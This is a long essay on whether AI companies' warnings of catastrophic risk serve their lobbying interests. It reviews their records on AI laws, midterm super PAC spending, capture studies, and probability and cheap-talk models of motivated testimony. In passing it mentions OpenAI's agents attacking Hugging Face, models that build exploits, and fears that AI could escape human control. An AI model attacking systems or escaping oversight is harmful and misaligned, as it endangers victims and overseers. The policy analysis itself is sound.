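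Beijing and Trump attacked different parts of the proposal. Trump objected to the slower pace at home, which would help China, and Beijing objected to the controls on chips and distillation, which would hurt it. The two accusations therefore don't cancel out, and criticism from both sides doesn't show that the proposal is about right. In the arithmetic above, slowing the American pace by a quarter shortens the American lead by three months in a year, and controls that slowed the Chinese pace by a quarter would restore those months. Whether the whole plan helps or hurts China depends on how well each part works, which neither government tried to estimate.

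The American accusations also conflict with one another. Burry thinks a slowdown would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from Chinese competition, and Trump thinks it would let that competition win. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He was assuming that a slowdown would ruin these companies, while Burry's claim that they want one for profit depends on it enriching them.

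Both governments had reasons to object whether or not AI is dangerous, so their objections are poor evidence about the danger. China would oppose any plan that denied it American chips, and Trump, who had promised to win the AI race, would oppose any plan to slow down. Some of their later actions are more informative. During a state visit that Trump hosted in September, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump had previously called AI's dangers a hoax, but by the end of the month he had persuaded six executives to sign safety commitments.

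## What AI companies sought when laws were written

If companies warn about AI to burden their rivals, they should push for strict, binding rules that spare themselves. They could openly seek an exemption. A former congressional staffer described a less obvious method to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company persuades legislators to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money. A company with this plan should want a strict bill in private as well as in public, and should resist attempts to weaken it.

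We would expect nearly the opposite if Daniel Kokotajlo is right to accuse companies of talking about danger to use up the political will to act. The companies would sound alarmed in public and then ask legislators for weak rules or none.

### Which companies the laws covered

Most American bills on catastrophic risk apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) to train a model. The Nvidia H100, a typical AI chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140 million. Some bills also have a revenue test.

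The table gives the main thresholds. The last column is partly an estimate because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. The Utah figures come from Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The figures for the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Law or bill | Threshold | Companies above it |
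|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, probably Mistral |
| SB 1047, California (2024, never became law) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | None known at the time, but soon the largest developers |
| SB 53, California (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI |
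| RAISE Act, New York (first version, June 2025) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Much the same five |
| RAISE Act (final version, December 2025) | Close to SB 53, including the $500 million | The same five |
| HB 286, Utah (2026, failed) | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in yearly revenue | The same five |
| FRONTIER Act (2026, pending) | 10²⁶ operations | The same five, and any smaller developer that trains on this scale |

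These thresholds are too high to cover an ordinary startup, and they also excluded some serious competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, the basis of the model that made it famous in January 2025. That is 3% of the American threshold. A company that wanted to use the law against low-cost rivals would have asked for a much lower threshold.

SB 53 fits the staffer's description better, because it mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Anthropic had published a framework in 2023. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and all of them had published something by the time the law passed. The law therefore put little extra burden on Anthropic or its rivals. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic made in sales every 75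 minutes in October 2025. Critics can still argue that a modest law makes a stricter one easier to pass.

### The record, company by company

The "code" in this table is a document that companies can sign to show how they will comply with the EU AI Act. The EU published it in July 2025. A dash means the company was less prominent on that law.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | State laws in general |
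|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied for lighter duties, later signed the code | Opposed | Did not endorse | Welcomed the final version | Wants federal rules only |
| Anthropic | Signed the code | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Criticised the first version, welcomed the final one | Opposed a ten-year ban on them |
| Google | Lobbied for lighter duties, later signed the code | Opposed | – | – | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
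| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | – | – | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Elon Musk supported it | – | – | Sued over Colorado's AI Act |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | – | Opposed | Criticised | Funds a group that fought its sponsor | Wants one national approach |

### OpenAI: licences in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

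In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Economists expect established firms to want this kind of control over entry to their market, and the request is the best evidence that OpenAI hoped to use safety rules against competitors.

OpenAI's conduct in Europe looks different. A week after the hearing, Altman said in London that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. In June, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, then one of its main models, was not itself a high-risk system, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses. On that view, most of the Act's duties would fall on the customers. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not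 treat general-purpose models as high-risk, and it gave their developers a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the text.

OpenAI then opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that Congress should deal with such risks. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later Altman told another Senate hearing that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing a model. While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or an agreement with a federal agency.

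OpenAI warned about catastrophe and then opposed most of the binding rules that would have applied to it. An attempt to raise rivals' costs would hardly explain this, since SB 1047 would have burdened Google and Meta as well. Kokotajlo's version of the charge explains it better, and so does the marketing version, which doesn't depend on any law. The opposition could also be innocent, since someone who takes the danger seriously can think one federal law would address it better than fifty state laws. But Congress passed no such law between 2023 and 2025, and anyone who knew this was likely had reason to accept a state law in the meantime.

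### Anthropic: support for rules, after changes

Anthropic asked for large changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. The bill would have let California's attorney general sue a developer over poor safety practices before any disaster, and created a new state office to oversee frontier models. Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly against companies that had caused a catastrophe, and wanted no new office. Legislators accepted much of this. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain, and Anthropic never formally endorsed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

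A company trying to hurt its rivals with SB 1047 would have wanted to keep the lawsuits and the office. Anthropic asked legislators to remove them, which made the bill cheaper to comply with for every developer it covered. Some safety campaigners see this as proof that the company asks for regulation in public and weakens it in private. Anthropic said it wanted the changes because the science of AI safety was still immature. Both accounts are consistent with the letters, but neither supports the claim that Anthropic wanted a harsh law.

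The RAISE Act is more awkward for Anthropic. In June 2025 Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations, and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". Opponents of AI regulation usually make the same argument about small firms. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so it would mostly have bound Anthropic and its largest competitors, and no small companies. Its sponsor, the state legislator Alex Bores, called Clark's claim misleading. The final version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

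Still, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which applies to it, and opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, which would have freed it from such rules. Sacks's charge fits this behaviour somewhat better than it fits OpenAI's, because Anthropic backed rules that were cheap for it to follow. But for the charge to hold, the rules must also be expensive for someone else, and none of the laws Anthropic supported before 2026 was. The measures Amodei has asked for since September, such as compulsory evaluators and speed limits, could be much more expensive. If Congress required them, rivals without evaluators would have to catch up with Anthropic, but the speed limits would bind Anthropic too.

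### Companies that deny the danger

Yann LeCun, while he was at Meta, called the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival "complete B.S." Partners at Andreessen Horowitz have said similar things in milder terms. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed SB 1047, so the charge of exaggerating a danger to win strict rules doesn't fit them. Any regulatory capture in this case would be the kind that leaves an industry with weak rules.

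*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares some of the arguments against SB 1047 with a "deny and delay" tactic from earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies said regulators should wait for more evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The paper also examines a well-known article by 17 researchers that called for evidence-based AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms.

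The comparison with tobacco is limited, since nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. But they have a good answer to Casado, which is that some laws produce evidence. A law that makes developers publish their tests and report incidents would help to determine how large the added risk is. Someone who opposes strict rules for lack of evidence is harder to believe if they also oppose disclosure rules.

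xAI doesn't belong with either Meta or OpenAI. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, he supported SB 1047, and in Europe his company signed the part of the code that deals with catastrophic risk and rejected the rest. But xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which was about discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Supporting rules about future disasters while fighting rules about present harms is what critics like Emily Bender would predict. Among the companies in the table, xAI fits the diversion charge best, although it fits on the strength of two laws and one voluntary code.

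### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress can override state laws, a power lawyers call preemption. The Senate voted against the ten-year ban in July 2025, but that didn't settle whether Congress should override state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that resembled SB 53, and the bill died.

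In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions and consumer groups objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

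The two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to let states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one.

Whether a company wants federal law to be a ceiling or a floor for state laws is a better test of its aims than its support for "a national standard", which most of the industry says it wants. A ceiling lets one weak act of Congress cancel every strict state law, while a floor means companies must obey whichever law is stricter. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic supports laws like those of New York and California. OpenAI's position leads to a ceiling, though a ceiling could be strict. Anthropic's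 is closer to a floor, and Amodei wrote this autumn that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

Anthropic's reputation suffered when its draft federal bill leaked in October. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company known for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to write a weaker bill, unless the weaker version better suited its own practices.

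Trade groups continue to argue for uniform rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent state laws would cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so companies that want federal law to limit state AI rules have probably missed their best chance for now.

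### $117 million in the midterm elections

People connected with OpenAI and Anthropic also funded opposing sides in the November 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs. These groups may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national approach with light rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, $100 million linked to Andreessen Horowitz | $40 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei |
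| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied on Public First for that group's figures. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. Leading the Future's better success rate doesn't show that it was more persuasive, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

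Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York City and lost. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $21.3 million of spending on his primary in federal records, a little less than the sum of the figures in the table, which includes Public First's own count. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries in total, including the Bores race. Afterwards both mostly avoided close races, which Sledge attributes to the public's growing dislike of AI. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

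Leading the Future's advertisements seldom mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, copying a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. It also said that Meta had set aside $65 million for two super PACs of its own to spend on state elections.

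OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, but Brockman is OpenAI's president, and the company's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive the group. If OpenAI's leaders warned of catastrophe because they wanted strict rules, it would be odd for Brockman to give $25 million to a campaign for light rules. He had planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested about the attack on Bores. OpenAI's staff and its president evidently wanted different things, so it is risky to attribute a single motive to the company.

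Anthropic's donations are the strongest evidence in this record for Sacks's charge. Anthropic sells frontier models, and it gave $40 million to Public First, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter regulation of them. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but a donation that pays for salaries and research still frees other donors' money for election advertisements. Public First also supports export controls on AI chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

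On the other hand, one of the candidates Public First helped elect to Congress was Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic had thought the first version of SB 1047 too strict. A company that only wanted convenient rules would be taking a risk by helping to elect him, since he may now write a federal law that it likes even less.

### Interviews, news articles and public comments

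Individual cases can't show how common each kind of lobbying is. Several researchers have tried to measure it, and they mostly found companies arguing for fewer rules.

Interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024 suggest the same. The experts raised fears of weak or absent rules far more than the idea of burdening competitors. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others, as an important method of influence. A company could do this by talking about extinction, but the experts described companies spreading arguments against regulation. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, as Kokotajlo's version predicts.

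Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and the researchers chose people partly through their own contacts. They left out anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, which avoided one bias but excluded the people who knew most about the companies' plans. The interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047 and long before Anthropic spent money on politics. Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

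The survey of news coverage by Birhane and colleagues gives a similar picture. In 49 of their 100 articles they found a narrative that justified capture, and they sorted these narratives into 11 groups. Besides the two most common, which were stifled innovation and red tape, the groups were:
- the national interest
- competitiveness
- inconsistent rules
- innovation first and regulation later
- threats to freedoms and rights
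- lawmakers who misunderstand technology
- AI as a collective need
- government inefficiency
- self-regulation

None of the 11 is about catastrophic risk. The closest is the national interest, which includes warnings about losing an AI race. Yet one of the periods studied included the British government's AI summit of November 2023, where catastrophic risk was a main subject. If companies were often using warnings of catastrophe to win favourable rules, reporters at that summit had a good opportunity to notice.

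But the method may have hidden some cases. The coders were looking for arguments that excuse weak rules or rule-breaking, so they might not have recorded an executive's plea for strict rules as a narrative of capture. The choice of articles also made a large difference. Of the 25 from a private discussion forum for researchers, 40% mentioned lobbying, compared with 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The two coders initially recorded no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 articles. They then settled their differences by discussion, which doesn't show that other coders would reach the same answers. The articles end in March 2025, before SB 53, the RAISE Act and the super PACs.

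Companies can also influence rules by flooding officials with technical information that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers concluded that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators this way. The study did not cover private meetings, so it would miss companies that relied on those instead.

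One result does look like exaggeration by business. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 organisations and individuals who answered a survey and sent a written statement when the EU was preparing the AI Act in 2020 and 2021. They had a language model rate the concern about AI's risks in each statement, and compared the rating with the survey answer. Business associations expressed more concern in their public statements than in their survey answers, and the gap was larger for them than for any other group.

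This could mean that they feigned concern for regulators' benefit. But the survey measured how worried people were, while the model rated how prominent worry was in a text, and the two measures had almost no correlation (0.03). An association might write at length about risks because the EU had asked about them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say that their figures do not directly measure strategic intent.

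## When a speaker's motive bears on whether a warning is true

The lobbying record shows that several AI companies stood to gain from what they said about danger. How much this counts against their warnings depends on whether listeners can check the claims or have to trust the companies.

### Arguments and testimony

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI, compared the two situations in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. Then two other people make surprising statements about physics, one with a detailed explanation and references, the other with an argument full of leaps of faith. The listener can now judge the arguments, which are better evidence than reputation, and once he fully understands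 an argument, he learns little more by finding out who made it.

A speaker's motive matters when readers have to take a claim on trust. Amodei's September essay on pacing contains both arguments and testimony. Anyone can read about the break-in at Hugging Face and judge whether it supports his fear of a far more damaging attack within a year, and that reasoning would be just as good or bad if one of his critics had written it. But Amodei also wrote that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Outsiders can see the new models, but only people inside the companies know how much of the research AI is doing. When David Sacks told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that he didn't see what they saw in the lab, he was refusing to take this sort of claim on trust.

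An argument also functions as testimony when the listener can't follow it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He counted the experts' interests as one kind of evidence, along with their arguments, track records and standing among other experts. A legislator who can't assess a technical paper on deceptive AI has good reason to ask who paid for it, and much more reason than a researcher who can repeat the experiment.

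### Bulverism

Someone who rejects a claim purely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake after the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. In the extract reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), the five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume his opponent is wrong and explain how the error came about. Lewis argued that a critic should prove the opponent wrong before looking for the causes of the mistake.

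The headline of *La pregunta no es si tienen razón o no*, in Uruguay's El País, openly breaks this rule by telling readers that the question isn't whether the AI companies are right but why it suits them to frighten people. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came close to doing the same in September 2026. He said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. Hong (2026) reported his explanation of other executives' warnings of disaster in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Even if Huang is right about the danger, it doesn't follow that those executives have ulterior reasons, because people can be honestly mistaken.

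The El País article is more careful than its headline. It notes that by June OpenAI was already considering delaying its share sale until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. Altman gave safety as the reason for the delay months later. The article concludes that safety may not be the whole explanation, but it doesn't conclude that Altman was lying. This is a reasonable use of motive because the disputed claim is about Altman's own reasons.

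In Lewis's main example, he does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. He wrote that the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the sum, and that studying his psychology won't help. But this assumes he will hand over the accounts. If he wanted to buy a car on credit and refused to show a bank statement, the dealer would be foolish to ignore how badly he wanted the car. The same problem arises with AI companies, which have published some of the evidence for their warnings and kept some private.

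### When a charge of bias is fair

Logic textbooks typically treat an allegation of self-interest as irrelevant to the merits of what someone has said, according to David Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. But Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, think a charge of bias can be useful in a discussion, especially where hard evidence is lacking and people have to rely on witnesses or experts.

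In an example from Krabbe and Walton, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are greatly exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company, which she hadn't mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's reply is fair because it gives the others a reason to stop taking Wilma's claims at face value and shifts the burden onto her to support them. It doesn't refute her, though listeners often treat such a reply as decisive. Wilma can admit that a coal director would be expected to say this and cite an independent investigation that reached the same conclusion.

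If Wilma instead called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could accuse her of hypocrisy for helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. AI executives face it too. When they play down the danger, critics compare them to tobacco companies, and when they warn about it, critics ask why they are still building the technology. Both replies can be fair, but if critics accept no answer to either, the executives' words can't count as evidence for or against anything.

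Krabbe and Walton call it poisoning the well when an attack shuts off every answer. In their example, two critics attack a politician who supports a war. One says the politician has just bought a lot of stock in an arms company, and the other says that as a member of his party he can never judge the matter objectively. The politician can answer the first critic by selling the shares or producing evidence that doesn't depend on him, but he can't answer the second. Krabbe and Walton regard the second attack as always fallacious in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement. Burry's accusation about share sales has a similar problem, since no decision about a sale could count against it.

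Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can let a personal attack sway people even when they recognise that it is irrelevant.

### How much a warning is worth

Probability can describe more exactly how a motive affects testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous, then hears a warning from someone who would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real. To judge how much the warning should raise that estimate, the listener also needs to know how often the speaker would warn if there were no danger.

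Suppose ten of 100 technologies are dangerous, and two speakers each warn about nine of those ten. The first speaker gains nothing from alarm and also warns about nine of the 90 safe technologies. Half of this speaker's 18 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise a listener's estimate that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 50%. The second speaker profits from alarm and might warn about 54 of the safe technologies. Only nine of this speaker's 63 warnings would then be correct, so hearing one should raise the estimate to only about 14%.

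The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if there is no danger.

| Speaker | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | About 14% |
| Warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

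A listener multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 9 raises those to even odds, or 50%, and a ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

If the speaker would warn equally often whether or not the danger was real, the listener learns nothing and the estimate stays at 10%. A motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. This is easy to miss when the listener learns of the motive late. A listener who thought a speaker was disinterested, moved to 50%, and then learned that the speaker profits from alarm should go back down to 14%, which is still slightly higher than before the warning. The drop only corrects an earlier mistake, though it can feel like good news about the technology.

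A warning is reassuring only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger. A critic could argue that tobacco companies kept quiet about a danger they knew was real, so perhaps a company says its product could kill everyone only when it is sure the product won't. If AI companies would warn 30% of the time about a real danger and 60% of the time about an imaginary one, a warning should lower the estimated probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 5%. But the critic needs evidence of that pattern, and showing that the companies profit from alarm isn't enough.

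All these percentages are invented, and critics and defenders of the companies disagree mainly about how often the companies would warn if there were no danger. Surveys of independent researchers and records of what executives believed before they had anything to sell can help estimate that figure. The companies' motives also matter less when people without a stake give warnings. If a disinterested speaker has already raised a listener's estimate of the probability of danger to 50%, a company's warning raises it only to 60%, even if the two reached their views independently, so the listener would lose little by ignoring the company.

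A warning can't change the mind of someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Huang probably didn't mean his "0%" literally. If he did, the results of a safety test couldn't change his mind either.

### What cheap talk can convey

The calculation treats the speaker's habits as fixed, but a speaker who knows that listeners will discount a warning may exaggerate more to compensate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information a speaker can still convey through "cheap talk", where making a statement carries no penalty and the listener can't check it.

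Suppose a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a government wants to set rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The company wants them ten points stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals. If the government believed the company, it would report a danger of 40 as 50. The government would learn to subtract ten, so the company would add 20, and soon the government could no longer use the company's numbers to judge the danger.

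A vaguer message can still be believed. The company might say only "low", which the government takes to mean a danger of 0 to 30, or "high", which means 30 to 100. The government then sets strictness at the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A company that sees a danger of 20 wants a strictness of 30. It will honestly say "low", because 15 is much closer to 30 than 65 is.

How much the company can convey depends on the gap between what it wants and what the government wants. The table uses the simple version of the model from Wolitzky's economics lecture (*Lecture 4*, 2024). This version assumes that every level of danger is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rule adopted and the rule that side wants.

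| Gap | What the company can credibly tell the government |
|---|---|
| None | The exact level of danger |
| 2 points | Which of five ranges it is in: 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 or 64–100 |
| 10 points | Which of two ranges: 0–30 or 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

These are the best possible results, but the government can always ignore the company, which then has no reason to say anything meaningful. The ranges also get wider towards the top, so a speaker known to favour alarm can be fairly precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. Sacks made a similar complaint in May 2025. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he said that Amodei had a habit of picking "the most sensationalist version" of a concern that might be legitimate. A listener who agreed with Sacks could still learn from Amodei that a concern exists, but not much about its size.

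The model may make companies look less credible than they are. It assumes that lying has no consequences, whereas a company caught lying can lose customers or face lawsuits. It also measures danger on a single scale. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one in two to two in three. Similarly, a company that exaggerates every danger could still be believed about which is worst, as long as it doesn't profit more from fear of one than another. Anthropic doesn't quite meet this condition, since it sells an AI model that finds software flaws and may gain more from alarm about hacking than about biological weapons.

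### Claims that outsiders can check

Economists contrast cheap talk with what Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, calls "verifiable disclosure", where people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Published test results come close to this. When Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits, Epoch AI could compare the model with others, and the result did not depend on what Anthropic stood to earn.

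A speaker's motive can even help listeners interpret silence. Suppose everyone knows that a company has run a standard hacking test and wants its model to look formidable. The company would publish a score of 90 out of 100. If it published nothing, people would assume it scored lower, so a company that scored 80 would also publish to avoid being taken for one that scored 50. The same reasoning applies to lower scores, so silence suggests that the company has little to show.

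This works only if listeners know that the test exists and what the company wants them to think. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may get all the relevant facts from a single interested party. A less sophisticated one generally can't count on competing parties to bring out the facts, but it helps if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that this helps because all the facts can come out if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants people to know it.

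AI seems to meet that condition, since safety campaigners would publicise evidence of danger and Nvidia would publicise evidence of safety. But neither can disclose evidence from unreleased models at Anthropic or OpenAI, because they don't have access to them. Outside evaluators with access would help if the companies couldn't stop them from publishing.

Withholding details can also be responsible. A company that had found a way to shut down hospitals shouldn't publish the instructions to prove its claim. It can show them to a government body instead, and the British AI Security Institute did test Mythos directly. But tests verify only what they measure. A hacking score is good evidence that a model can hack, but predicting that its successors will escape human control takes further reasoning, which readers have to judge on its merits.

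### The accusers' interests

In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis added that Bulverists think their own beliefs have reasons while their opponents' beliefs have only causes. Many people who accuse AI companies of self-interest also have a financial interest in the outcome. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of corporate accusers, but this is also a charge of bias, so it shifts the burden of proof onto those firms without showing that they are wrong.

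Nvidia has the most money at stake. Demand for its AI chips had raised its value to $5.3 trillion by September 2026, and a slowdown could reduce that demand. In January Huang suggested that companies asking governments for heavier regulation might not be acting in society's interest, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*. CBS News later asked him why Americans should trust him on safety, given his company's incentives. He answered that Nvidia's success depended on its products being used safely and that its value would fall otherwise. Amodei and Altman could say the same about their companies, but Huang doesn't accept it as a reason to trust them.

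The calculation above also works for denials. Suppose a chip maker would deny the danger 90% of the time if there were none and 60% of the time if it were real. A listener who put the chance of real danger at 10% should lower it to about 7% after hearing the denial. But Huang may also have some reason not to dispute frightening claims about AI, because if they help to sell AI, they help to sell Nvidia's chips too.

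Huang also makes arguments that can be judged without trusting him. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he says that nobody forces a company to launch an unsafe product and that liability law already punishes companies that do. This is a serious argument about accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue. It is weaker for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds what the company could pay, and it fails for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Huang added that if laboratories really couldn't contain their experiments, they would have to shut down. A shutdown would go further than anything Amodei has proposed, and Nvidia would lose some of its largest customers. But Huang gave up little by saying this, because he thinks the companies can contain their experiments.

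Developers of open-weight models would lose from rules that require safeguards nobody can remove. Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta when he called the fear of extinction nonsense, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Scott Alexander mentions this in an Astral Codex Ten essay defending people who warn about AI against the charge that they do it for money. Krabbe and Walton think it can be reasonable to answer one charge of bias with another, but they warn that doing so often turns a discussion into a quarrel. LeCun's company is a reason not to accept his reassurance on trust, but it has no bearing on the case for open models. One easily checked point in that case is that an open-weight model from a Chinese company helped defend Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Opponents can reply that attackers can use open models too, and people can weigh these two points without knowing who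 employs LeCun.

Venture investors want the startups they fund to grow without expensive rules. The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz’s AI Crusader* describes how Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz met regulators in Washington in June 2023 to counter the alarms raised by Altman and Musk. While there, he recorded a video with his boss, Marc Andreessen, who announced the "good news" that AI would not murder everyone on the planet. An investor in AI startups would probably say this whether or not it was true, so his statement provides almost no evidence either way.

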